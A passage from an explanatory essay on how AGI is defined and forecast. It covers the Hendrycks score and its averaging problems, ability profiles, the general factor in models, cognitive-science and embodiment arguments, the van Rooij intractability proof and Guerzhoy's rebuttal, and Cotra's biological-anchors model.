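GPT-4 scored zero in four areas, but GPT-5 did so only in long-term memory storage. To earn points there, a system has to remember new things, such as the name of someone it met yesterday or how a user likes balance sheets laid out. Both models scored zero for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), which is part of the memory retrieval area.

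Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strengths can hide such gaps. A model that can take in a very long text may seem to remember a project when it is only rereading the whole record each time. They think people who mistake this for real memory may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably have higher total scores, since GPT-5 missed some of the reasoning points on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, which the latest models nearly always solve. Memory scores may have changed less, as Epoch AI's board-game test suggested that current systems are still bad at learning from experience.

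### Nearly finished or not begun

The total also depends on how one combines the area scores. Suppose a system scores 100% in nine areas and 0% in long-term memory storage. The ordinary average is 90%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero. The next table shows what happens as the system's memory improves.

| Long-term memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
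|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |

The ordinary average assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. That seems wrong for memory, since a brilliant person who forgot every conversation overnight could not hold most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about an AI with a score of 90% and no long-term memory, and recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative to their average. But the geometric mean is too sensitive to scores near zero. If the other nine scores are 100%, improving memory from 0% to 1% raises the total by 63 points, so a tiny error in one test could decide whether AGI looks close.

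The score also depends on which areas are measured. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological model to measure how general an AI is, but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. On that measure, a perfect mind without a body would score 50%, while Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 100% and call it AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that basing a definition on an established theory only partly anchors it, because whoever applies the theory still has to choose the weights, how to add up the scores and how to adapt human tests.

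### Profiles instead of a total

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties and doesn't combine them into a single score. The list draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

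One proposal is to give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The tasks should be private, so that no system can have trained on them. The result is a profile showing what share of the people the system beat on each faculty. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work.

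So far, the profiles describe only imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to fill these gaps.

A profile can also set a higher standard than it seems to, because few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, only one person in 11 would do so. A forecaster who required this of AGI would be waiting for a system more evenly able than most people.

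### The general factor in people and in models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He suggested that all the tests draw on a single general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists agree that the pattern exists but disagree about its cause. It may come from one underlying capacity, such as the speed of the brain, or from many separate processes that different tests share or that help each other develop.

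Researchers have found an even stronger factor when they test language models instead of people. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a factor accounting for about 66% of the variation across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer himself found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

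These figures don't prove that models have one general ability, though someone who believes in one, as participants in the trivia experiment seemed to, could take them as proof. Models differ from each other in ways that people don't. Krakauer's models span several years, and companies built each new one to be better than the last, so later models are better than early ones at everything. Among children aged four to fourteen, scores in reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball would also be correlated, because older children are better at all three, but that wouldn't show that throwing depends on the same ability as reading. Models' scores may also be correlated because models learn from much of the same text and companies try to raise scores on well-known benchmarks.

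The benchmarks may be too alike. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac say this similarity probably inflated their result. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence, partly because such intelligence would have to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

A general factor also can't show that every model lacks some ability. Correlations depend on differences between test takers, so if all the models score zero on long-term memory, the analysis leaves memory out. The remaining benchmarks could be perfectly correlated even if no model had any long-term memory. The size of the factor therefore doesn't measure how close the models are to AGI.

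The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after companies began training models specifically to reason. The two groups had only eight and four models, respectively, so this is only weak evidence. In a more recent example from the ARC leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%), but their scores on ARC-AGI-3 were far apart (72.4% and 2.6%).

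### Tests made for people

In 1905 the psychologist Alfred Binet published the first modern intelligence test, with 30 short tasks such as counting coins, remembering digits and naming parts of the body. It predicted quite well how children would do at school. A short test can work for people because their abilities come in familiar combinations, so results on a few tasks can predict results on thousands of others. Nobody has shown that the same tasks can do this for machines. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that memory and arithmetic questions, once hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer.

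Human tests can also make machines look worse than they are. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, the test taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that leading models did worse than most people when shown the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given the same problems in words. Similarly, models did much worse on ARC puzzles after an engineer enlarged the grids, a change that would hardly bother a person. For these models, the puzzles partly tested visual perception, so a forecaster who took the scores as a measure of reasoning would have overestimated how far AI still had to go on reasoning.

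Burnell and colleagues expect that some parts of human cognition will not matter for machines, and they judge a system only by what it can do, not how it does it. This is reasonable if the tests are varied enough, but examiners still have to decide what counts as the system. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. Long-term memory would raise the same problem. A model could pass many memory tests by looking up yesterday's conversation in a file, and examiners would have to decide whether the file is part of the system or an outside aid.

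To validate such tests for machines, researchers would have to show that the scores predict something else, as IQ scores predict how people do at school and work. They could check, for example, whether models with higher AGI scores are better at jobs they have not trained for. Without such evidence, a precise score can make a forecaster too sure of how much is missing. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan thinks that AI researchers often speak with too much confidence about machine intelligence and ways of measuring it, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

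### From a percentage to a date

Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has used the definition to make a forecast. In his article with Laura Hiscott, he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in it.

A straight line through the two published scores gives almost the same date. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 95% in September 2028. But the gains were uneven. Ten of the 30 points came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not handle at all in these tests, and none came from long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. Memory storage is worth 10 points out of 100, so a score above 95% requires more than half of them,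 and a straight line through the two memory scores stays at zero.

Khoja and Hiscott went through the missing abilities instead of relying on such a line. They judged that long-term memory needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models, and that ordinary research and engineering would supply the rest. Khoja's forecast is therefore largely a guess about when someone will make that breakthrough. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who thinks AGI needs several deep ideas, could accept every score in the table and still expect AGI to take decades.

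The definition does make their disagreement easier to locate, because each can say which area will hold AI back and for how long. It also shows when forecasters are predicting different events. Khoja and Hiscott contrast their view with that of OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who thinks AGI is about a decade away, but they admit that he may mean a different kind of system. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from AI that can do almost all jobs, and from AI that can do all AI research by itself. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

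People can accept the same definition and still have very different expectations. Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus both co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, though three months earlier they had disagreed sharply about how fast AI would progress in mathematics. To find out how much a shared definition narrows the range of forecast dates, researchers could ask one group of forecasters when AGI will arrive and another when a model will score above 95%, then compare the spread of their answers.

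## Does cognitive science give reasons to think AGI is far away?

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI still have to judge how hard the missing abilities will be to build. Cognitive scientists study these abilities in people, drawing on psychology, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. Several have argued that present AI systems lack something essential to human thought, which would make early dates for AGI too optimistic. But they disagree about what is missing, and some researchers from the same fields think AGI is already here.

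### The ingredients of human thought

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) proposed what a machine would need in order to learn as people do. Infants have an intuitive physics, which lets them follow objects over time and notice when something moves in an impossible way. They also have an intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Lake and colleagues considered the hallmark of human learning to be model building, which means explaining observations through their causes. Someone who knows how objects and people generally behave has less to learn about each new task, and so needs few examples.

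They illustrated the gap with *Frostbite*, an old video game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of practice, a Google DeepMind program scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours.

Later systems show signs of all these ingredients, though each sign leaves room for doubt.

| Ingredient | A sign of it in AI systems | A reason for doubt |
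|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | Claude Fable 5.2 controls a simulated robot much better than its predecessor did | It scored only 64.9% on that benchmark |
| Intuitive psychology | GPT-4 answered 95% of classic questions about what other people are thinking | GPT-6.2 Astra has great trouble working out what its user wants |
| Causal models | AI agents can find the cause of a fault in a program and fix it | Programs are far more predictable than most of the world |
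| Learning from few examples | GPT-6 Astra solved most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person | Current systems seem bad at getting better with experience at a complex board game |

Earlier evidence was more negative. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) tested whether models that accept images could match people at intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology. The models fell short in all three. Models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

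Learning from few examples is the hardest ingredient to judge. GPT-6 Astra picked up the ARC games quickly, but only after training on an enormous amount of text and practice problems. The *Frostbite* player also had a lifetime of experience handling objects and playing games. A fairer comparison would count everything the person had learned from since birth and everything the model had been trained on. By that measure, people are still far better at learning from few examples. In Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation at Princeton University, Melanie Mitchell said that ChatGPT had reportedly trained on 5,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered.

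Machines' inefficient learning matters to a forecast mainly where examples are scarce. Companies have plenty of computer code to train on and can generate new mathematics problems, but few records exist of how a particular hospital ward copes with an unusual week. A forecaster who counts such work as part of AGI has to estimate when machines will be able to learn it from fewer examples, or when companies will collect more records of it.

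Mitchell named two other missing abilities: metacognition and memory of one's own experiences. She had also shown that when she asked ChatGPT for a picture of a room with no elephant in it, it produced one with an elephant and replied that there was none. This looked like a failure to understand, but her fellow speaker, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, pointed out that the chatbot passed the request to a separate image program and had no access to the result. Google and OpenAI had just released models that generated images themselves and seemed free of the problem, and Mitchell said she now had to update her talk often.

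Another of Narayanan's examples is harder to attribute to how engineers had connected the parts. He played rock-paper-scissors with chatbots, letting them choose first and then typing the winning move. When he asked how he had won every time, a chatbot would suggest that he was good at reading robot minds. Almost none gave the correct explanation, that he had seen their choice before making his own. This failure could come from a lack of metacognition or just from too little practice with such games. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, but the conversation alone does not show which is correct.

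The list of ingredients was a good description of what machines lacked in 2016, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting when they would improve. Lake and colleagues saw promise in combining neural networks with separate methods for building models of the world. Since then, companies have made most of their progress by training larger networks on more data. A forecaster who had estimated how long engineers would need to design each ingredient would probably have predicted that today's abilities would arrive later than they did.

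### Whether a mind needs a body

Turing suggested in 1950 that an examiner might ask a machine for a sonnet, and ChatGPT can now write one. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), by a robotics group at Brown University, argues that language models still lack something profound despite their fluency. Many researchers who study robots or child development think the missing element is a body that acts in the world.

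One version of this view is based on how minds develop. According to the University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and their abstract reasoning later builds on these experiences. For example, a child has already struggled to lift things when they learn the word "heavy", whereas a language model learns the word only from text.

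A stronger version doesn't require a humanlike body. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, wrote that bodies matter because general intelligence requires feedback from an environment and the ability to adapt to it. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, similarly contrast systems that perceive, act, remember and learn with systems that learn from a fixed collection of data. For example, a child who wonders whether a tower of blocks will stand can push it and find out, while a model that learns only from text depends on what people chose to write about towers.

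People who argue that intelligence doesn't need a body often mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who in later life communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Conner objected that Hawking still had a body and set his own goals. Hawking had also walked, talked and handled objects for about twenty years before his illness. His case shows that a mind can keep working with very little movement, but not that a mind could develop without movement.

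AI agents are a better reply to Conner's version. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try something else, so it gets feedback from an environment without having a body. A computer is a much simpler environment than a kitchen, but much paid work is done on computers. The developmental version is also less plausible now that disembodied models have become better at controlling robots.

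Even if a mind does need a body, AGI need not be far away. Paolo and colleagues call embodied AI the next step towards AGI, but companies could take that step quickly or slowly. A ten-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 44,000 hours of bodily experience. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would collect as much in just over two days. ChatGPT, however, reportedly needed 5,000 times as many words as a child. If robots needed 5,000 times as much bodily experience, the same thousand robots would take 30 years to collect it, and collecting it within a year would take 30,000 robots. Video and simulated practice could reduce the robot hours needed, and poor sensors could increase them. The delay therefore depends on how efficiently robots learn and how many of them companies build, and we can't infer either from the claim that a mind needs a body.

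### A proof that AGI is intractable

Engineers might be able to supply the ingredients and bodies that AI systems lack, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no one can build a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that thinks like a person could exist in principle.

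The proof begins with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behavior that a person might show in it, and comes from a probability distribution called D. The engineer can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The method has to produce a program A, no larger than a fixed size, such that

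Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviors, B_s is the set of behaviors a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length in bits of the situation's description. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 5 of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The program must beat that rate by a margin ε(n), which can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The method doesn't have to work every time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and make it easy because, if even this is infeasible, building a real human mind should be harder.

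Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. A method that needs *n*² steps handles a 100-bit situation in 10,000 steps. One that needs 2^n steps would take about 40,000 years, even on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of *n*-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program below a certain size predicts every label correctly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. It sounds easy because the two cases are so different, but a cipher could have produced the labels, and its output looks random to anyone without the key. The computer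 scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Give the method the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings, repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats coin tossing, conclude that a perfect program exists. If not, conclude that none does.

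This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" and expect rigorous tests to expose them. They also don't think engineers could build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to build and join the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

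In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out that the proof has a gap because the meaning of D changes. In the description of the problem, D is the way people behave. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, including one that uses a cipher. A method might fail on the strings in step 2 even if it learned human behavior, and then there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy concludes that the proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

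Human behavior is highly structured. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and a learning method suited to such patterns can succeed where a general one would fail. Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones or to recognize the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, although a neural network did the latter well in 2012.

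Van Rooij and her co-authors stress that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows plenty of distributions that no human being would produce. Someone might also defend the proof by saying that people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including ciphers, so human behavior must contain cases that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out just any procedure. If the data include the person's written steps, learning may become easier. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, a machine cannot predict the result, but neither could another person. Van Rooij and Guest have nonetheless repeated the conclusion, writing that psychologists should realize that AI systems "cannot scale."

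The performance of language models also counts against the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues write that the AI systems people actually produce must fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. That standard is an average over situations as they naturally occur, so a system can make a few bizarre mistakes and still meet it. When a language model continues a text, it chooses a word that a person might have chosen far more often than random guessing would. A defender could say that writing is only a small part of human behavior, and that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. But the theorem doesn't give a level of complexity at which learning becomes impractical, so it could not support a claim about the next few decades even if the proof were sound.

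In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time, then the appearance of language on Earth would have been absurdly lucky, unless a basic assumption of computer science is wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem covers only learning from data, could answer that evolution had billions of years and didn't work by copying examples of human behavior.

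Guerzhoy also examines more familiar arguments from two computer scientists, among others. Yann LeCun thinks machines need a model of the world, and Judea Pearl thinks they need to reason about what would happen if someone intervened. In theory, a large enough neural network can represent almost any such mechanism, so Guerzhoy interprets many of these arguments as claims that language models can't learn the mechanism from a feasible amount of data. On that interpretation, experiments are needed to find out whether machines can learn these mechanisms, and a failure in one generation of models doesn't show that the next will fail.

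### Language models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think that people who ask how close language models are to AGI misunderstand what the models are. Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, and her coauthors compare large models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A market price summarizes the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, but the market is not a mind. A language model likewise summarizes an enormous body of text and can rearrange it on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a coauthor, describes the models as more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds.

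People and other animals perceive a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies pass on what people discover this way and depend on people to discover it. Farrell and colleagues argue that more data and computing power would improve the summary but would not turn it into an intelligent agent. If they are right, forecasters who extrapolate language models' scores are measuring progress toward something other than AGI. They don't claim that machines could never be agents, since human brains are physical systems too. In March 2025 they thought that robots and other systems that try to learn about the world directly were very far from human ability, but they did not predict when such systems would reach it.

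Their account implies that large models should do best in situations common in their training data and worst in new ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with this, because no one had written such a proof before. One could reply that Claude relied on a century and a half of mathematicians' work, had early guidance from Levent Alpöge and could check its steps by computer. But the computer checking weakens the comparison with a library, because models that train on problems with checkable answers learn partly from their own successes and failures. Farrell and Shalizi restated their view in May 2026, in a paper discussed in oook.info's *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

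The view fits better with how current systems handle goals. Claude Fable 5.2 worked on an operating system for eight days, but people had given it the project. A forecaster who thinks AGI must choose its own projects can still see a large gap between current systems and AGI. Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, that gap may not matter, because a system that never chose a goal might still do most human professions as well as a typical person.

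### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. The four are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, and think that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. People judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the researchers want to judge machines the same way.

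They sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarizes:

| Level | What a system has to do | Met, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Read and write, and hold an adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Win olympiad gold medals, solve doctoral-level problems in several fields and reason competently about creative and practical matters | Yes |
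| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people do so |

In a Turing test in March 2025, for instance, judges thought OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was human 73% of the time, more often than they thought the real people were. Chen and colleagues also mention mathematics, scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed, and readers who preferred stories by language models to those by expert human writers.

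Chen and colleagues reject most of the reasons for thinking that current AI lacks something essential. They say a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances, so a chatbot that correctly infers that a dropped glass would have survived on a thick carpet has at least part of one. They don't think slow learning matters either, because a chess player who took ten years to reach master strength is as good as one who took a year. They compare a system without its own goals to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. In a passage quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they accuse some skeptics of predicting that machines will fail at whatever is just beyond their current abilities.

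In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out a problem with the four researchers' definition of general intelligence. They define it by what people can do, but dismiss the view that it requires a body as biased in favor of humans. If controlling one's movements is one of the things human minds do, a system without a body lacks part of what the definition requires.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world. In Capraro's summary, reported in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), general intelligence originally meant being robust, reliable and able to generalize, and success on a benchmark doesn't show that a system can deal with something new. Epoch AI tested models on its own office work and none passed, which supports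 their argument.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, argued against judging intelligence by behavior alone. A large enough table of prepared answers could respond well to every question without being intelligent. Maudlin thinks people can infer intelligence from one another's behavior because they know what sort of thing a person is. Similarly, shoppers recognize fruit at a glance, but they would look more carefully if they knew the shop was full of convincing imitations.

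Most forecasters can set Maudlin's table aside, because they define AGI by what a system can do. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* points out that a person can accept that a machine is useful while denying that it thinks. But the warning about imitation fruit also applies to forecasts of ability. Someone who sees a system do well on a hundred tasks has to guess how it will do on the next thousand, and that guess should depend on how the system produces its answers.

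The three levels get steadily harder for people, so a person who reaches the highest can usually manage the others. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis comes at least close to the superhuman level, but current models are still unreliable at ordinary office tasks. We therefore can't infer from a model's success at the highest level that it can manage the others, as we usually could with a person.

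Some researchers take this as a sign that machines have a different kind of intelligence. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who compared the arrival of chatbots to a space alien suddenly learning to talk to people, and asked what kind of intelligence chatbots have if it isn't human. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments rather than one capacity, and that any single measure of it would be arbitrary.

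### From missing abilities to dates

Among these skeptics, only van Rooij and colleagues mention a number of years, and their theorem doesn't support it. This is not surprising, since someone can understand thought very well without knowing how fast engineers will reproduce it. Narayanan similarly criticizes AI researchers for often predicting the end of jobs they barely understand. His example is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Knowing the job better would have helped Hinton, but a radiologist would also have needed to know something about AI to give a good date.

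A forecaster can still use an argument from cognitive science by estimating how likely it is to be right and what would follow. For example, suppose that a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if bodily experience is unnecessary, but only a 20% chance if it is necessary. With a probability *c* that it is necessary, the overall chance is

P = 0.2c + 0.7(1 − c)

| Probability that AGI needs bodily experience | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
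|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 100% | 20% |

Even a forecaster who is certain that AGI needs bodily experience can't rule out AGI by 2035 for that reason alone, because companies might give AI systems that experience in time. To justify a probability much below 20%, the forecaster would need evidence about how fast robots learn, and experiments are more likely than theories of the mind to provide it. Since cognitive scientists disagree about embodiment, few people have good reason to put *c* near 0% or 100%.

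New results should change *c*. The case for embodiment will be stronger if models that train on robots' experience also get better at planning and at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and weaker if models that learned mainly from text keep getting better at controlling robots.

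## Do forecasts based on the brain or on the history of technology do better?

Cognitive scientists can describe what AI lacks even if they don't know when engineers will develop it. Some forecasters have tried to forecast when AGI will arrive without first defining intelligence. They use neuroscience to estimate how much computation a mind needs, or the history of technology to estimate how often ambitious research succeeds.

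### From the brain to a price

Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in *Mind Children*. From what scientists knew about the retina, he estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations (simple calculations, such as adding two numbers) per second. He expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but human-level AI did not follow.

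Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed the best-known successor to Moravec's method, the "biological anchors" model. She wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. When she released the model in 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of its numbers were still uncertain.

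Cotra first estimated how much computation the brain does. Scott Alexander (2022), a blogger, explains the estimate in *Biological Anchors*. The brain has roughly 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to about one computer operation, which gives 10^15 operations per second. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, thought the true figure was probably between 10^13 and 10^17. Cotra assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than nature, so she used 10^16.

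Moravec's forecast had stopped at the computation needed to run a mind, but training a model takes far more. Cotra estimated that a network of this size would have about 10^15 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, or about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. From the way training needs had grown with the size of earlier networks, she calculated that

training computation ≈ H × 10^30 operations

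where H is the "effective horizon length" in seconds. This is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It may be a second for guessing the next word of a text and years for running a company. (METR's time horizon is different, since it measures the tasks that a finished model can complete.)

Cotra didn't know which horizon AGI would need, so she used three ranges. She added three estimates that depend more directly on biology. The table combines the typical requirements in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* with the weights that Alexander reports.

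| Anchor | What training would take | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs by age 32, with adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with H up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
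| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

(Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%.) The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The highest figure is ten trillion times the lowest. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 operations per second for each animal. That rate is about right for a nematode, a tiny worm, and nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. The lifetime anchor gives a much lower figure. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second for 32 years performs only about 10^24 in total, ten times what GPT-3's training took. Cotra thought AGI could not take so little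 computation, partly because the things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and she adjusted the figure well upward.

Her last step was to predict when someone could pay for the training. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, over 100 times the world's annual economic output. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

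- the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it was a million times lower;
- the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP;
- better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years.

The model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her most aggressive assumptions gave a median of 2040 and her most conservative ones 2090.

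### Why the growth rate matters so much

It may seem strange that requirements so far apart can produce a usable date. The reason is that computation grows exponentially. Forecasters combine the computation available and the efficiency of algorithms into a single figure, effective computation. If it grows by *g* powers of ten each year, then

years to wait = (log₁₀ of the requirement − log₁₀ of what is available now) ÷ *g*

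The table shows the wait, assuming that 10^26 operations are available now and that effective computation grows either tenfold a year (growth exponent *g* = 1) or about 3.2-fold a year (*g* = 0.5).

| Requirement | Tenfold a year | 3.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 10^33 | 7 years | 14 years |
| 10^36 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10^41 | 15 years | 30 years |

If effective computation grows tenfold a year, a millionfold error in the estimate of how much is required shifts the forecast date by only six years. But halving the exponent, so that computation grows about threefold a year, doubles the time needed to reach any given requirement. Forecasters using this method should therefore worry less about estimates based on synapses and nematodes than about how fast effective computation is growing.

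Alexander tested the model in 2022 by changing several assumptions at once. He gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors, cut the maximum spending by a factor of ten, and assumed that hardware would improve more slowly and algorithms faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of his changes offset others. He was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, and that Metaculus users, some of whom may have read Cotra's draft, had the same median. The methods may have agreed because they were right, but a forecaster choosing so many uncertain numbers could also have unintentionally picked ones that lead to a respectable date.

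### Whether a different design needs what a brain needs

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is a mistake. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He thinks brains and AI systems also use computation very differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they don't know how either would turn it into general intelligence. Alexander illustrates this objection with an imagined Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that space travel will arrive when people can build ships as big as the Moon.

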